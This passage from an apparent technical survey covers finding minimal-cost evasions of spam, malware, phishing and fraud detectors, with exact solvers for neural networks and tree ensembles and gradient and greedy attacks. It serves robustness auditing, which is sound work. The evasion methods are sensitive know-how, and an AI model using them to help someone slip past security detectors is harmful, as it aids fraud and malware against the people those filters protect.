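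Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They knew the filters' weights, so they could find the true minimum by sorting and compare the attack's results with it. The median evasion required a change at most 17% larger than the minimum, and the worst required one 50% larger. These figures exclude the 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other in which the attack couldn't start because the words it was allowed to swap revealed no relevant features.

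So keeping a linear filter's weights secret adds little to how much an attacker must change a message to evade it. The larger obstacle is the number of queries. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter took 261,000 test messages, which a mail provider would probably notice. With two shorter lists of 1,000 words each, the medians were 25,000 and 23,000. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the approach to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, again with polynomially many queries.

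### Exact answers for neural networks

For neural networks, a defender who wants the exact minimum usually uses a general-purpose solver. Satisfiability solvers answer yes/no questions, such as whether any permitted input within cost c gets the other label. Carlini and colleagues used a verifier of this kind, querying it repeatedly to close in on the minimum.

The other approach is a mixed-integer program. It suits networks built from ReLU neurons, which output y = max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs plus a constant. Suppose z must lie between a negative number L and a positive number U. With a variable a that is either 0 or 1, the neuron becomes four linear constraints:

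y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua, y ≤ z − L(1 − a).

If a = 1, the constraints force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. Writing every neuron this way, and adding constraints for the permitted inputs, turns the network into a problem that standard solvers can handle. With m neurons there are up to 2ᵐ on/off patterns. The solver avoids checking them all by letting some of the variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the cost for a group of patterns. If that bound exceeds the cost of an evasion it has already found, it discards the group. Tight values of L and U help a great deal because they can show that a neuron is always on or always off, in which case it doesn't need the variable a.

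A* can also give guarantees for networks when a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the score can change. In 2018, Wu and colleagues used A* to compute lower bounds on the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example. They searched a grid of pixel values and used the Lipschitz constant to bound the error from ignoring images between the grid points. Discrete inputs have no values between grid points, so this error disappears. But a large Lipschitz constant still makes the distance estimates too small to be useful.

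Much of the work on exact solvers comes from research on explaining decisions. A *counterfactual explanation* describes changes to the input that would have changed a model's decision, such as changes that would have got a loan approved. Finding the nearest counterfactual, the one that requires the least change, is the same problem as finding a minimal-cost evasion if the permitted changes and their costs are the same. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) calls a set of features a "contrastive reason" if changing them can change the decision. If an attacker can change any feature to any value at a cost of 1 per feature, the minimal adversarial cost is the number of features in the smallest contrastive reason.

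Recent results show how quickly exact search becomes difficult. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed-integer methods on four datasets about credit, income and reoffending. The networks had 64 neurons per layer, and the solver had 60 seconds and four processor threads for each case. The table shows how often the better of two methods proved its answer optimal when distance was the sum of the absolute changes.

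| Depth of network | Proved optimal | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 46.8% | 60 seconds (the limit) |
| 8 | 31.5% | 60 seconds (the limit) |

A one-minute limit is short for a security audit, where a defender might let the solver run overnight on a few important cases. Most features in three of the datasets were also continuous or had many levels, so results could differ for purely categorical inputs. The choice of method also mattered. The better method checked whether an answer existed within a given distance, then adjusted the distance. The other minimised the distance directly, and at depth 8 it found an answer for at most 2% of cases in any dataset.

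The cases that a solver finishes aren't typical. On the home-equity credit data at depth 8, the better method returned answers for only 7% of cases, at a median distance of 0.032. DASH, a fast search without a guarantee, found an answer for every case, at a median distance of 0.436. The solver evidently succeeded mainly where a very small change was enough. A defender who averaged only the proved minimums would therefore greatly underestimate how hard the network is to evade.

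The same selection affects the evidence that fast methods find near-minimal answers. DASH came within 5% of the optimum in 99% of the cases where the solver proved one for this distance, but the cases with a proven optimum were mostly easy. Only the solver can show that no answer exists, which it did for four combinations of model and person.

A solver that runs out of time can still provide a lower bound, based on the distances it has fully ruled out. Pal and colleagues suggest combining such bounds with the answers from DASH. For a larger network, this would give the defender a range containing the minimal adversarial cost, even if the solver can't find the exact value.

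## Exact attacks on tree ensembles

For a single decision tree, one pass from the leaves to the root finds the minimal adversarial cost. But most tree-based detectors, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, add up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. One change to an account can lower the output of some trees and raise the output of others, so solving each tree separately does not give the minimal cost for the ensemble.

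An ensemble's score has no useful gradient, because each tree's output is constant inside a leaf. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for an intrusion detector, adds XGBoost and LightGBM boosted trees partly for this reason. But the lack of a gradient doesn't make a model robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes XGBoost as highly susceptible to random search, which needs only the model's scores.

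The flat score also makes exact attacks possible. Each split compares one feature with a threshold. If the trees compare an account's age only with 30, 90 and 400 days, they treat all ages between 30 and 90 days alike. K thresholds cut a feature into K + 1 intervals, and choosing one interval for each feature gives a box in which every input has the same score. The trained trees therefore define all the intervals that matter, so a defender doesn't have to sort continuous features into buckets and worry about smaller evasions between the grid points. The difficulty is the number of boxes, since fifty features with nine thresholds each give 10⁵⁰.

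### Trees as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input gets a given label from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, even with no limit on the input's distance from the original. This is easy for a linear model with independent features, since each feature can be set separately to the value that most favors the label.

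Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of m clauses such as "A or not B or C". For each clause, they build a tree that outputs +1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. A single false clause outweighs all the true ones, so the sum of the outputs is positive only if every clause is true. A fast method for finding an input with a positive sum would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

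For ensembles that arise in practice, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for a minimal-cost evasion as a mixed-integer program. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a detector has two yes/no features, X and Y, and two trees:

- Tree 1 gives +1.0 if X = 0 and −2.0 if X = 1.
- Tree 2 gives −1.5 if X = 0, +3.0 if X = 1 and Y = 0, and +0.5 if X = 1 and Y = 1.

An account with X = 1 and Y = 0 scores −2.0 + 3.0 = 1.0, and the detector flags scores above zero. Changing X costs the attacker 1 unit and changing Y costs 2.

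The program has a 0/1 variable for each distinct split condition, here x and y. Trees that test the same condition share its variable, which prevents them from assuming different inputs. Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Call them a₀ and a₁ for tree 1, and b₀, b₁₀ and b₁₁ for tree 2. The program is then to minimise the cost

(1 − x) + 2y

subject to

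- a₀ + a₁ = 1 and a₁ = x
- b₀ + b₁₀ + b₁₁ = 1 and b₁₀ + b₁₁ = x
- b₁₁ ≤ y ≤ 1 − b₁₀
- 1.0a₀ − 2.0a₁ − 1.5b₀ + 3.0b₁₀ + 0.5b₁₁ ≤ 0.

The first two lines select one leaf per tree and make it agree with x. The third makes tree 2's leaf agree with y, and uses inequalities because tree 2 doesn't test Y when X = 0. The last line requires the score to pass. Once x and y are fixed, the constraints force every leaf variable to 0 or 1, so Kantchelian and colleagues declared them continuous. This leaves the solver fewer variables to branch on.

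The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, which means changing X alone. Its objective value is 1, and the resulting score is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. To prove that this is minimal, a solver can first let x and y take fractional values. The minimum objective value is then 2/3, at x = 1/3. Since the objective value of any actual change here is a whole number, every evasion has a value of at least 1.

A numerical feature with thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K needs K variables, where pᵢ is 1 if the feature is below τᵢ and 0 otherwise. A value below one threshold is also below all higher ones, so the program adds the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K. This leaves K + 1 valid patterns, one per interval, and a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant can assign any penalty to each pattern. Kantchelian and colleagues used this to minimise L0, L1 and L2 distances, and added one more variable for L∞. The same construction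 works for dollar costs and for features that are harder to raise than to lower, provided the total is a sum over features. Another linear constraint can keep a one-hot category valid.

### How robust the trees were

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the program on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted model, with 1,000 trees, misclassified 0.25% of test images, and the random forest, with 80 trees, misclassified 0.20%. Two logistic regression models misclassified 1.5%. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, the researchers computed the smallest change that flipped the label. Despite their accuracy, the two tree ensembles were the least robust models under all four norms.

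The comparison with the neural network and the support vector machine is uneven. These models had no exact solver, so their results came from gradient and greedy attacks and are only upper bounds on the minimum. The comparison with the linear models is fair because the solver found exact minimums for them too.

They then tried to harden the boosted trees. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to fool the current model, then trained on the original and altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, they used more than 11 million altered images. The hardened model's test error was 0.20%, slightly lower than before, although its trees had to be deeper.

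The hardened model's robustness was also much harder to measure. The solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasion it had found after an hour. Evading the hardened model took more pixel changes than evading any of the others, which is encouraging but doesn't prove it was more robust, since a smaller evasion may exist. Under L1, L2 and L∞, however, the evasions found were smaller than the minimums for the original trees. The hardened model's true minimums can't be larger than the evasions found, so training against one kind of attacker had certainly made the model weaker against the others.

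### Which leaves can occur together

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the general-purpose solver with a search over combinations of leaves. (This is not the Chen team that suggested rating the cost of each change.) Each leaf has a box, the set of inputs that reach it. Two leaves from different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap. In the example, the −2.0 leaf of tree 1 and the −1.5 leaf of tree 2 are incompatible, because one requires X = 1 and the other X = 0.

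Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every leaf and a line between every two compatible leaves. They prove that a single input can reach a given set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when those leaves form a clique, meaning that every two of them are joined. It is enough to check pairs because each leaf's box consists of one interval per feature. If every two intervals in a collection overlap, the highest lower end lies below the lowest upper end, and the values between them belong to all the intervals. This holds for each feature separately, so the boxes share at least one input.

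The argument holds only when features can change independently. For example, suppose three leaves each require a different bit of a three-bit one-hot category to be 0. Any two of these leaves can occur together, because the remaining bit can be 1, but all three can't, because then no bit would be 1. With linked features like these, the graph includes some impossible inputs. Its lower bounds on the minimal adversarial cost remain valid, but a clique may not correspond to a real evasion.

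Finding the best clique takes exponential time in general, but only polynomial time if either the number of features or trees is fixed. For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues merge trees in small groups by listing the compatible combinations of leaves within each group and treating each combination as a leaf of one bigger tree. Adding up the best leaf value from each group gives a bound on the score. The bound ignores conflicts between groups, so it gets tighter as the groups grow, and it is exact when only one group is left.

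The table compares four ways of estimating the average L∞ distance from a test input to its nearest adversarial example for ordinary boosted trees. Features are scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Attack (upper bound) | Exact minimum | Merged trees (lower bound) | Fractional program (lower bound) | Time, exact | Time, merged trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
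| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Higgs (physics) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

The exact and fractional figures for Higgs cover 50 inputs instead of 500. Merging trees gave between 66% and 99% of the exact distance on these datasets, in much less time. The attack, which uses only the model's labels, did much worse on web spam, where its average distance was about 35 times the true minimum.

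### Choosing leaves one tree at a time

Each round of merging takes far more work than the last, so the method often stalls after a few rounds. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, avoid this with VERITAS, an A* search on the same compatibility graph. A state is a choice of leaves, one from each of the first few trees, whose boxes all overlap. Each step adds a compatible leaf from the next tree. Once a state includes a leaf from every tree, it describes a box of real inputs, and its score is the sum of the leaf values.

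VERITAS can search for the highest or the lowest score. An attacker who wants an input to be classified as harmless needs the lowest. For this search, g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far, and the heuristic h is the sum, over the remaining trees, of the lowest leaf value still compatible with the state.

This heuristic is admissible. In any complete choice of leaves that extends the current state, the leaf from each remaining tree must overlap with all the leaves already chosen. It is therefore among the leaves the heuristic minimizes over, so its value is at least that minimum. Summing over the remaining trees shows that h never exceeds the true remaining score. The heuristic is also consistent, because each new leaf can only shrink the box and rule out other leaves. Leaf values can be negative, unlike the costs in a transformation graph, but this is not a problem because every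 path ends after one leaf per tree.

In the two-tree example, the lowest leaf values are −2.0 and −1.5, but no input can reach both leaves, because they require incompatible values of X. The minimum score is therefore higher than their sum, −3.5. VERITAS detects the conflict in its first step.

| Leaves chosen | g | h | g + h | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | expands it first |
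| X = 1 | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | expands it second |
| X = 1, then X = 1 and Y = 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | returns it |
| X = 0 | +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | leaves it in the queue |
| X = 1, then X = 1 and Y = 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | leaves it in the queue |

The true minimum is −1.5, at X = 1 and Y = 1. The search doesn't have to complete the branch with X = 0, because nothing in it can score below −0.5.

### From the lowest score to the lowest cost

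The lowest-cost evasion may not have the lowest score. In the example, the attacker starts at X = 1 and Y = 0. Changing Y gives the lowest score, −1.5, at a cost of 2, but changing X costs only 1 and gives −0.5, which still evades the classifier.

To find a minimal distance, VERITAS therefore minimises the score within a limited region around the input. If the lowest score there is above zero, the region contains no evasion and the defender tries a larger region; if the region contains an evasion, the defender tries a smaller one. In the example, the lowest score is 1.0 with a budget of 0 and −0.5 with a budget of 1, so the minimal adversarial cost is 1.

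For an L∞ limit, the allowed region is itself a box, and VERITAS can discard all leaves outside it before the search begins. A limit on the total change needs a further check, because each leaf may meet the limit by itself while a combination does not. The search can compute the smallest total change needed to reach a state's box and drop the state if that change exceeds the limit. This is safe because the box can only shrink as the search continues, so the change needed to reach it cannot decrease. Devos and colleagues allow such checks, and in one example they limited how many words the search could add to the title and description of a YouTube video.

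The main robustness test of VERITAS used handwritten digits and boosted models with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit. It compared VERITAS with the merging method of Chen and colleagues on 1,260 searches for the minimal L∞ distance, each with ten region sizes. VERITAS proved its distance optimal in 99% of cases. In 59% of the 12,600 bound calculations, it matched the other method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster. But in 84.5% of the searches, the two methods ended with the same lower bound on the distance, so most of the gain was in speed and in proving the bound exact.

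If VERITAS stops early, the smallest g + h in the queue is a lower bound on the lowest score in the region, whereas in the earlier A* searches it was a lower bound on the cost. Any complete choice of leaves gives an upper bound. A robustness check only has to determine on which side of zero the minimum lies, so it can stop as soon as the lower bound is above zero, which proves that the region is safe, or as soon as it finds a complete choice that passes. If time runs out with zero between the bounds, the defender has to assume that an evasion may exist.

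To find complete choices sooner, VERITAS multiplies the heuristic h by a factor ε between 0 and 1. Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum score is then at most the score found divided by ε, but this can fail if leaf values are negative. Suppose one tree gives −10 if X = 1 and 0 if X = 0, and the next gives 25 if X = 1 and 6 if X = 0. With ε = 0.5, the search ranks X = 1 at 2.5 and X = 0 at 3, and returns 6. The stated bound is then 12, but the true maximum is 15. The bound from the unweighted g + h holds even when leaf values are negative.

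### Training trees that are easy to check

A defender who can choose how to train the detector can avoid much of this difficulty. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) train "large-spread" ensembles, in which any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the most an attacker can change each feature. Changing a feature can then cross thresholds in at most one tree.

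Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and can't interfere. Calzavara and colleagues let each tree cast one vote, so with 101 trees the attacker has to flip 51 in the worst case. Their checker finds the smallest change that flips each tree, sorts these changes and combines the 51 smallest. If the combined change exceeds the attacker's limit, the input is safe. The running time is close to linear in the ensemble's size.

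The table gives results for ensembles of 101 trees at the largest L∞ limit tested on each dataset. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose classification no permitted change can flip. It is given as a range where SILVA, the checker for ordinary trees, ran out of time on some inputs.

| Dataset | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
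|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Accuracy fell most on the two security datasets, by 9 or 10 percentage points. On web spam, robustness barely improved. The malware result is weaker than it looks, because Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread model relied more on categorical and ordinal features, which small changes can't affect. An attacker who can change a feature by only 0.015 can't flip a yes/no feature, but a real malware author might be able to.

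Limiting how many features the attacker may change suits discrete inputs better. Under this limit, the large-spread condition means that no two trees may share a feature. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) tested this with boosted trees, which add up scores instead of votes. Accuracy fell by at most 0.03 (from 0.99 to 0.96 on web spam). For web spam, 91% of inputs were provably safe when the attacker could change one feature, 86% with two and 79% with three.

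Checking these models uses almost the same table as checking a linear model with unequal costs, but each row adds a tree instead of a feature. Each leaf has a drop in score and a cost, which is the number of features the attacker must change to reach it. Checking 500 web-spam inputs this way took 2 seconds, while Kantchelian and colleagues' program took 902 seconds on ordinary boosted trees of the same size.

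For L∞ limits, checking takes time linear in the size of the ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues proved that it is still NP-hard for distances such as L1 and L2, and they claim the same for counting changed features. That last claim seems wrong for an ensemble written out in full. The attacker can't change more features than exist, so their table has a manageable number of columns. Their proof also creates a separate feature for every unit of each number in the original problem, which can make the ensemble exponentially larger than that problem.

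### Newer solvers

Many defenders have to measure a model that is already in use and can't retrain it. The time this takes depends heavily on the model's size. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) used the open-source solver SCIP to solve Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program on forests of 5 to 125 trees. Solving time grew steeply, perhaps exponentially, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made solving between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

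Exact methods can sometimes handle much larger ensembles. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for places where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. They used a similar mixed-integer program and solved most cases within about an hour and a half, for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8. This problem differs from finding a minimal-cost evasion, so the time limit doesn't directly apply there.

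Letting the solver change only the features that matter most also saves time. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), the full program reached a six-hour limit on a web-spam forest with 67% of the inputs still untried. When the solver could change only about a tenth of the features, it tried every input within an hour but missed 1.8% of the evasions. Running the full program whenever the restricted one found nothing took 2.1 hours. An evasion from the restricted program may not be minimal, because a smaller one may use a feature that was left out.

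Khouna and Emine (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compare three kinds of exact solver on ten datasets. Their method uses constraint programming, which gives each variable a list of possible values and removes those that can't be part of a solution. It represents numerical features as intervals between thresholds and keeps the original values of categories, without one-hot encoding. The other two are mixed-integer programming and MaxSAT, which looks for the assignment of true and false values that minimizes the number or total weight of broken optional conditions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, concludes that constraint programming is the most versatile. It recommends MaxSAT for forests in which each tree casts one vote, and finds mixed-integer programming still competitive when features have a moderate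 number of thresholds and the defender can reuse the program's setup for many inputs.

### Checking the solver's answer

A timeout leaves an input unresolved, and the measured robustness can depend on how a defender counts such inputs. Calzavara and colleagues gave SILVA ten seconds per input on ordinary boosted trees for web spam detection. At the largest perturbation limit, so many inputs timed out that robustness could have been anywhere from 0.61 to 0.97. Leaving out the unresolved inputs could bias the result towards inputs that are easy to verify.

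Numerical features can cause rounding errors at the thresholds. An input exactly on a threshold belongs to only one of the two neighbouring intervals, so an attacker has to move it slightly past the threshold to reach the other. Kantchelian and colleagues added 0.0001, which is about the solver's numerical tolerance. That is harmless if the minimal distance is 0.05, but it would be about an eighth of the 0.00076 average that Chen and colleagues found for web spam. It could also move the input past the next threshold if the two thresholds are very close together. Features that take only whole-number values avoid the problem, as long as the defender puts the real values back before testing the answer.

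The program can also return an "evasion" whose score is at or near zero and whose label is unchanged. Kantchelian and colleagues label an input positive only if its score is above zero, but the constraint in their program also accepts a score of exactly zero, and solvers allow small violations of every constraint.

Even a correct answer from an exact attack may not fool the deployed model, because the two may add up the same trees differently. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), which presents a checker called VoTE, warns that the checker and the model must use the same numerical precision and the same formula. Adding up the trees' outputs and then dividing by the number of trees can give a slightly different result from dividing each output first. XGBoost uses 32-bit arithmetic both to compare features with thresholds and to add up leaf values. *TreeWalker*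 (2026), a faster program for running tree ensembles, adds up the leaf values in 64 bits. On all 117,096 inputs to 292 XGBoost models, its sums were closer to the exact value than XGBoost's. A defender still needs XGBoost's less accurate sums if the deployed detector uses them to make its decisions.

The simplest test is to run every answer through the deployed model, in the format the model receives. If the label doesn't change, the answer isn't an evasion, and the defender should look for a rounding error, a different threshold or a constant missing from the sum. This test can't reveal the opposite error, where the solver rules out an input the deployed model would let through.

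The defender can cover both errors by solving the problem twice. Suppose the solver's score and the deployed score never differ by more than m. Requiring a score of −m or less gives an evasion that works despite rounding, so its cost is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial cost. Allowing any score up to +m includes every input that the deployed model might pass, so the minimum cost is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, rounding in the score can't have affected the result.

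## Gradient attacks and greedy search: fast answers without proof

Exact methods often run out of time on deep networks, large tree ensembles and inputs with thousands of features. Faster attacks follow the model's gradient or repeatedly make whichever single change looks best. These attacks give only upper bounds on the size of the smallest adversarial change.

### Gradient steps on a relaxed input

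A gradient attack treats a discrete input as if its bits could take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a relaxed input. The most common version is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how fast the score would change with each bit.
3. Move every bit a short way in the direction that lowers the score.
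4. Project the result, which means moving it to the nearest point where every bit is between 0 and 1 and the total change is within a budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label flips or the steps run out.
6. Round the bits to a valid input, or sample one, and run the classifier on it.

Suppose the four-signal account starts with a score of 2.6 instead of 3.2. Removing A, B, C and D still lowers the score by 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Each change counts as 1 toward a budget of 1.4, and each step is half the gradient. The first step moves the four bits by 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4, a total of 2.65, which the projection shrinks to 1.4.

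| Step | A removed | B removed | C removed | D removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third step reaches the relaxed optimum. A removes the most score per unit of change, and B removes the remaining 0.6, so the total change is 1 + 0.6/1.5 = 1.4.

No real account can have 40% of signal B removed. Rounding to the nearest valid input removes only A and leaves a score of 0.6, so the detector still flags the account. The true minimum is two changes, such as removing A and B. With the original starting score of 3.2, the relaxed optimum removes 80% of B, and rounding gives a valid input that evades the detector. The same attack on the same model can therefore succeed or fail depending on whether a fraction is above or below one half.

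Sampling treats each fraction as a probability. Each draw always removes A and removes B with probability 0.4, so ten draws have a 99% chance of finding the evasion. Sampling is less reliable when many bits are fractional. *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports that 49.4% of sampled updates on one set of graphs made the objective worse. Those updates were meant to alter data so that unauthorised models would learn little from it, which is a different task from evasion but also requires converting fractions to categories.

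The choice of norm can make rounding worse. Many attacks use an L∞ budget and move every bit by the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient. In the example, such an attack brings the score to zero after removing 0.49 of each signal, but rounding then restores the original account.

### What a relaxed answer proves

The relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost, because the fractional inputs include all the valid ones. Costs are whole numbers, so in this example the bound implies that no evasion can cost less than 2. Removing A and B evades the classifier at a cost of exactly 2, so 2 is the minimum.

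With unequal prices, the bound holds only if the relaxed cost of a valid change never exceeds its true cost. Kireev and colleagues give a formula that ensures this for a categorical feature:

relaxed cost = (price of the cheapest switch) × ½‖x − x′‖₁,

where x and x′ are the feature's bits before and after the change. A complete switch has an L1 length of 2, so the formula charges it the price of the cheapest switch, whichever category the attacker chooses. If switching to an iPhone costs $0.10 and switching to a laptop costs $0.30, both count as $0.10. Kireev and colleagues used the formula to generate training examples quickly, but it also works for lower bounds.

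The bound requires the exact relaxed optimum, which is easy to find for a linear model. On a neural network, a gradient attack may stop in a local minimum. Suppose it finds a fractional evasion with a cost of 1.7. The true minimum might be 1, if the attack missed a relaxed optimum of 0.5, or it might be 3. The fractional cost alone is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the minimal adversarial cost. It becomes a lower bound if the defender proves that it is the relaxed optimum. An attacker who turns the fractional evasion into a valid one can use the valid evasion's cost as an upper bound.

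When a gradient attack finds no adversarial example, that doesn't prove that none exists. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five gradient attacks on four models and eleven tabular datasets. One attack, the basic iterative method, is similar to PGD but starts at the original input. Against one transformer model, it became less successful as its budget grew. Its success rate fell from about 35% to almost zero on breast-cancer data, and from 100% to about 40% on particle-physics data. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the attack was missing adversarial examples that still existed, probably because its steps had become so long that they overshot. With steps a quarter as long and twice as many of them, the success rate stayed high at every budget.

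### Why gradient attacks leave categories alone

Three of the datasets in TabAttackBench contain categorical features. On two of them, Adult (incomes) and COMPAS (reoffending), every attack except PGD changed at most about 1% of the categorical columns when attacking a neural network. These attacks changed far more of the numerical columns, usually over 70%. On the third, which covers electricity prices, FGSM (a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign) and the basic iterative method changed 99% of the numerical columns and no categorical ones.

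He and colleagues conclude that the attacks are biased towards numerical features. But the same two attacks changed 40% to 52% of the categorical columns against logistic regression, so the networks must be part of the cause. The networks may look up each category in a table of learned vectors and pass no gradient back to the one-hot bits.

PGD changed about half of the categorical columns on every model. He and colleagues attribute this to its projection step, but its random start may explain it better. A random shift pushes about half the bits outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping undoes those shifts, so about half the bits would change even if the gradient were zero.

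Changing a bit also doesn't necessarily change the category. He and colleagues list 0.3 as the standard L∞ budget for PGD in this comparison. Within that budget, the bit for the current category stays at 0.7 or above and all the others stay at 0.3 or below, so rounding always restores the original category. Some reported PGD distances are larger than this budget allows, so some runs may have used a higher one.

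A defender whose detector takes mostly categorical inputs could therefore run a standard gradient attack, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

### Keeping the input valid at every step

CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, repairs the input after every gradient step, so it needs no final rounding step. It rounds whole-number features immediately. For each categorical feature, it adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and selects the category with the largest total. A single gradient may be too weak to change the category, but the total can grow large enough over several steps. The attack stops only when a valid input has fooled the model.

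It then tries to change fewer features. After each successful run, it scores every feature by its gradient times the size of its change, divided by the feature's range. It freezes the feature with the lowest score at its original value and runs the attack again. This removes up to half of the changes, and successful evasions still change 15% to 30% of the features. The procedure is greedy, so a smaller set of changes may exist.

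Finally, CaFA uses a solver to make the input satisfy rules, mined from the data, about which values can occur together. The solver may change some features, which can undo the evasion.

On a phishing dataset, CaFA produced inputs that satisfied one such set of rules and fooled the model in 87.6% of attempts. Ordinary PGD, carefully tuned, did so in 67.1%. Earlier researchers had reached only 60% and concluded that the rules made models more robust. These results suggest that their attacks were too weak to support that conclusion.

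Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to carry out the changes on 11 real phishing pages. Up to about 55% of the pages evaded the detector, though with so few pages the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths. Applying the mined rules made the changes no easier to carry out than changing fewer features did, because the rules missed subtle relations between different kinds of links.

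CaFA limits how much each numerical feature changes and how many features change, but it doesn't limit how much the attacker spends. To get an upper bound in dollars on the minimum cost of evasion, a defender has to price each evasion after CaFA finds it.

### Changing one feature at a time

An attacker can also use the gradient only to rank valid changes. Switching a one-hot feature from category j to category k turns bit j off and bit k on. If the gradient's values for those bits are gⱼ and gₖ, the predicted change in score is gₖ − gⱼ. The attacker makes the switch with the largest predicted drop, computes a new gradient and repeats. Each switch produces a valid input, so no rounding is needed. Saliency-map attacks, which Papernot and colleagues introduced for images, work in roughly this way.

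One gradient ranks all possible changes at once, but the ranking is exact only for linear models. A safer version uses the gradient to make a shortlist and then computes the real score of each candidate. Liu and colleagues do this for categorical data in *MUGEN* and accept only changes that improve the true objective. An attacker without gradients can query the model on every neighbouring input to get the real scores, but this takes many more queries.

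Whichever way the attacker ranks the changes, always taking the best one is hill climbing. It fails when changes work only in combination. Suppose a detector's score is

1 − 2pq − 0.4r,

where p, q and r are 1 for the changes that the attacker has made and 0 otherwise, and each change costs 1. Making p and q brings the score to −1, so the minimum is 2. But neither has any effect alone, while r lowers the score to 0.6. Hill climbing makes r first and then still needs both p and q, at a total cost of 3. If it stops when no single change helps, it never evades the detector at all.

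Beam search keeps the B best inputs at each stage and expands all of them before choosing again. With B = 2, it keeps r and either p or q after the first stage, so it finds the evasion with p and q at a cost of 2. This search could still fail against a detector that reacts only to three changes together.

Genetic search works on a population of inputs. It randomly changes some, combines features from pairs of others, and keeps the inputs that score best. It can make several changes at once, and because it doesn't need a gradient, it also works on tree ensembles. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with the genetic attack MoEvA2. When neither attack had access to the mined rules, MoEvA2 did better on two of three datasets against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. But it was much slower, and its evasions changed more features or changed them by larger amounts.

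### One scheme for many attacks

Kulynych and colleagues showed that many of these attacks are versions of best-first search, which repeatedly removes the best-scoring input from a queue, tests it, and adds its neighbours. The attacks differ in how they score inputs and how many they keep in the queue.

| Method | What orders the queue | Inputs kept | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | cost so far | all | minimum cost |
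| A* | cost so far plus an admissible estimate | all | minimum cost |
| Greedy best-first search | estimated closeness to evasion | all | none on cost |
| Beam search | any of these scores | best B | none |
| Hill climbing | any of these scores | best one | none |

Greedy best-first search guarantees only that if it exhausts a finite graph without finding an evasion, none exists. This holds because it never permanently discards an input. Beam search and hill climbing lack this guarantee because they may discard the only inputs that lead to an evasion.

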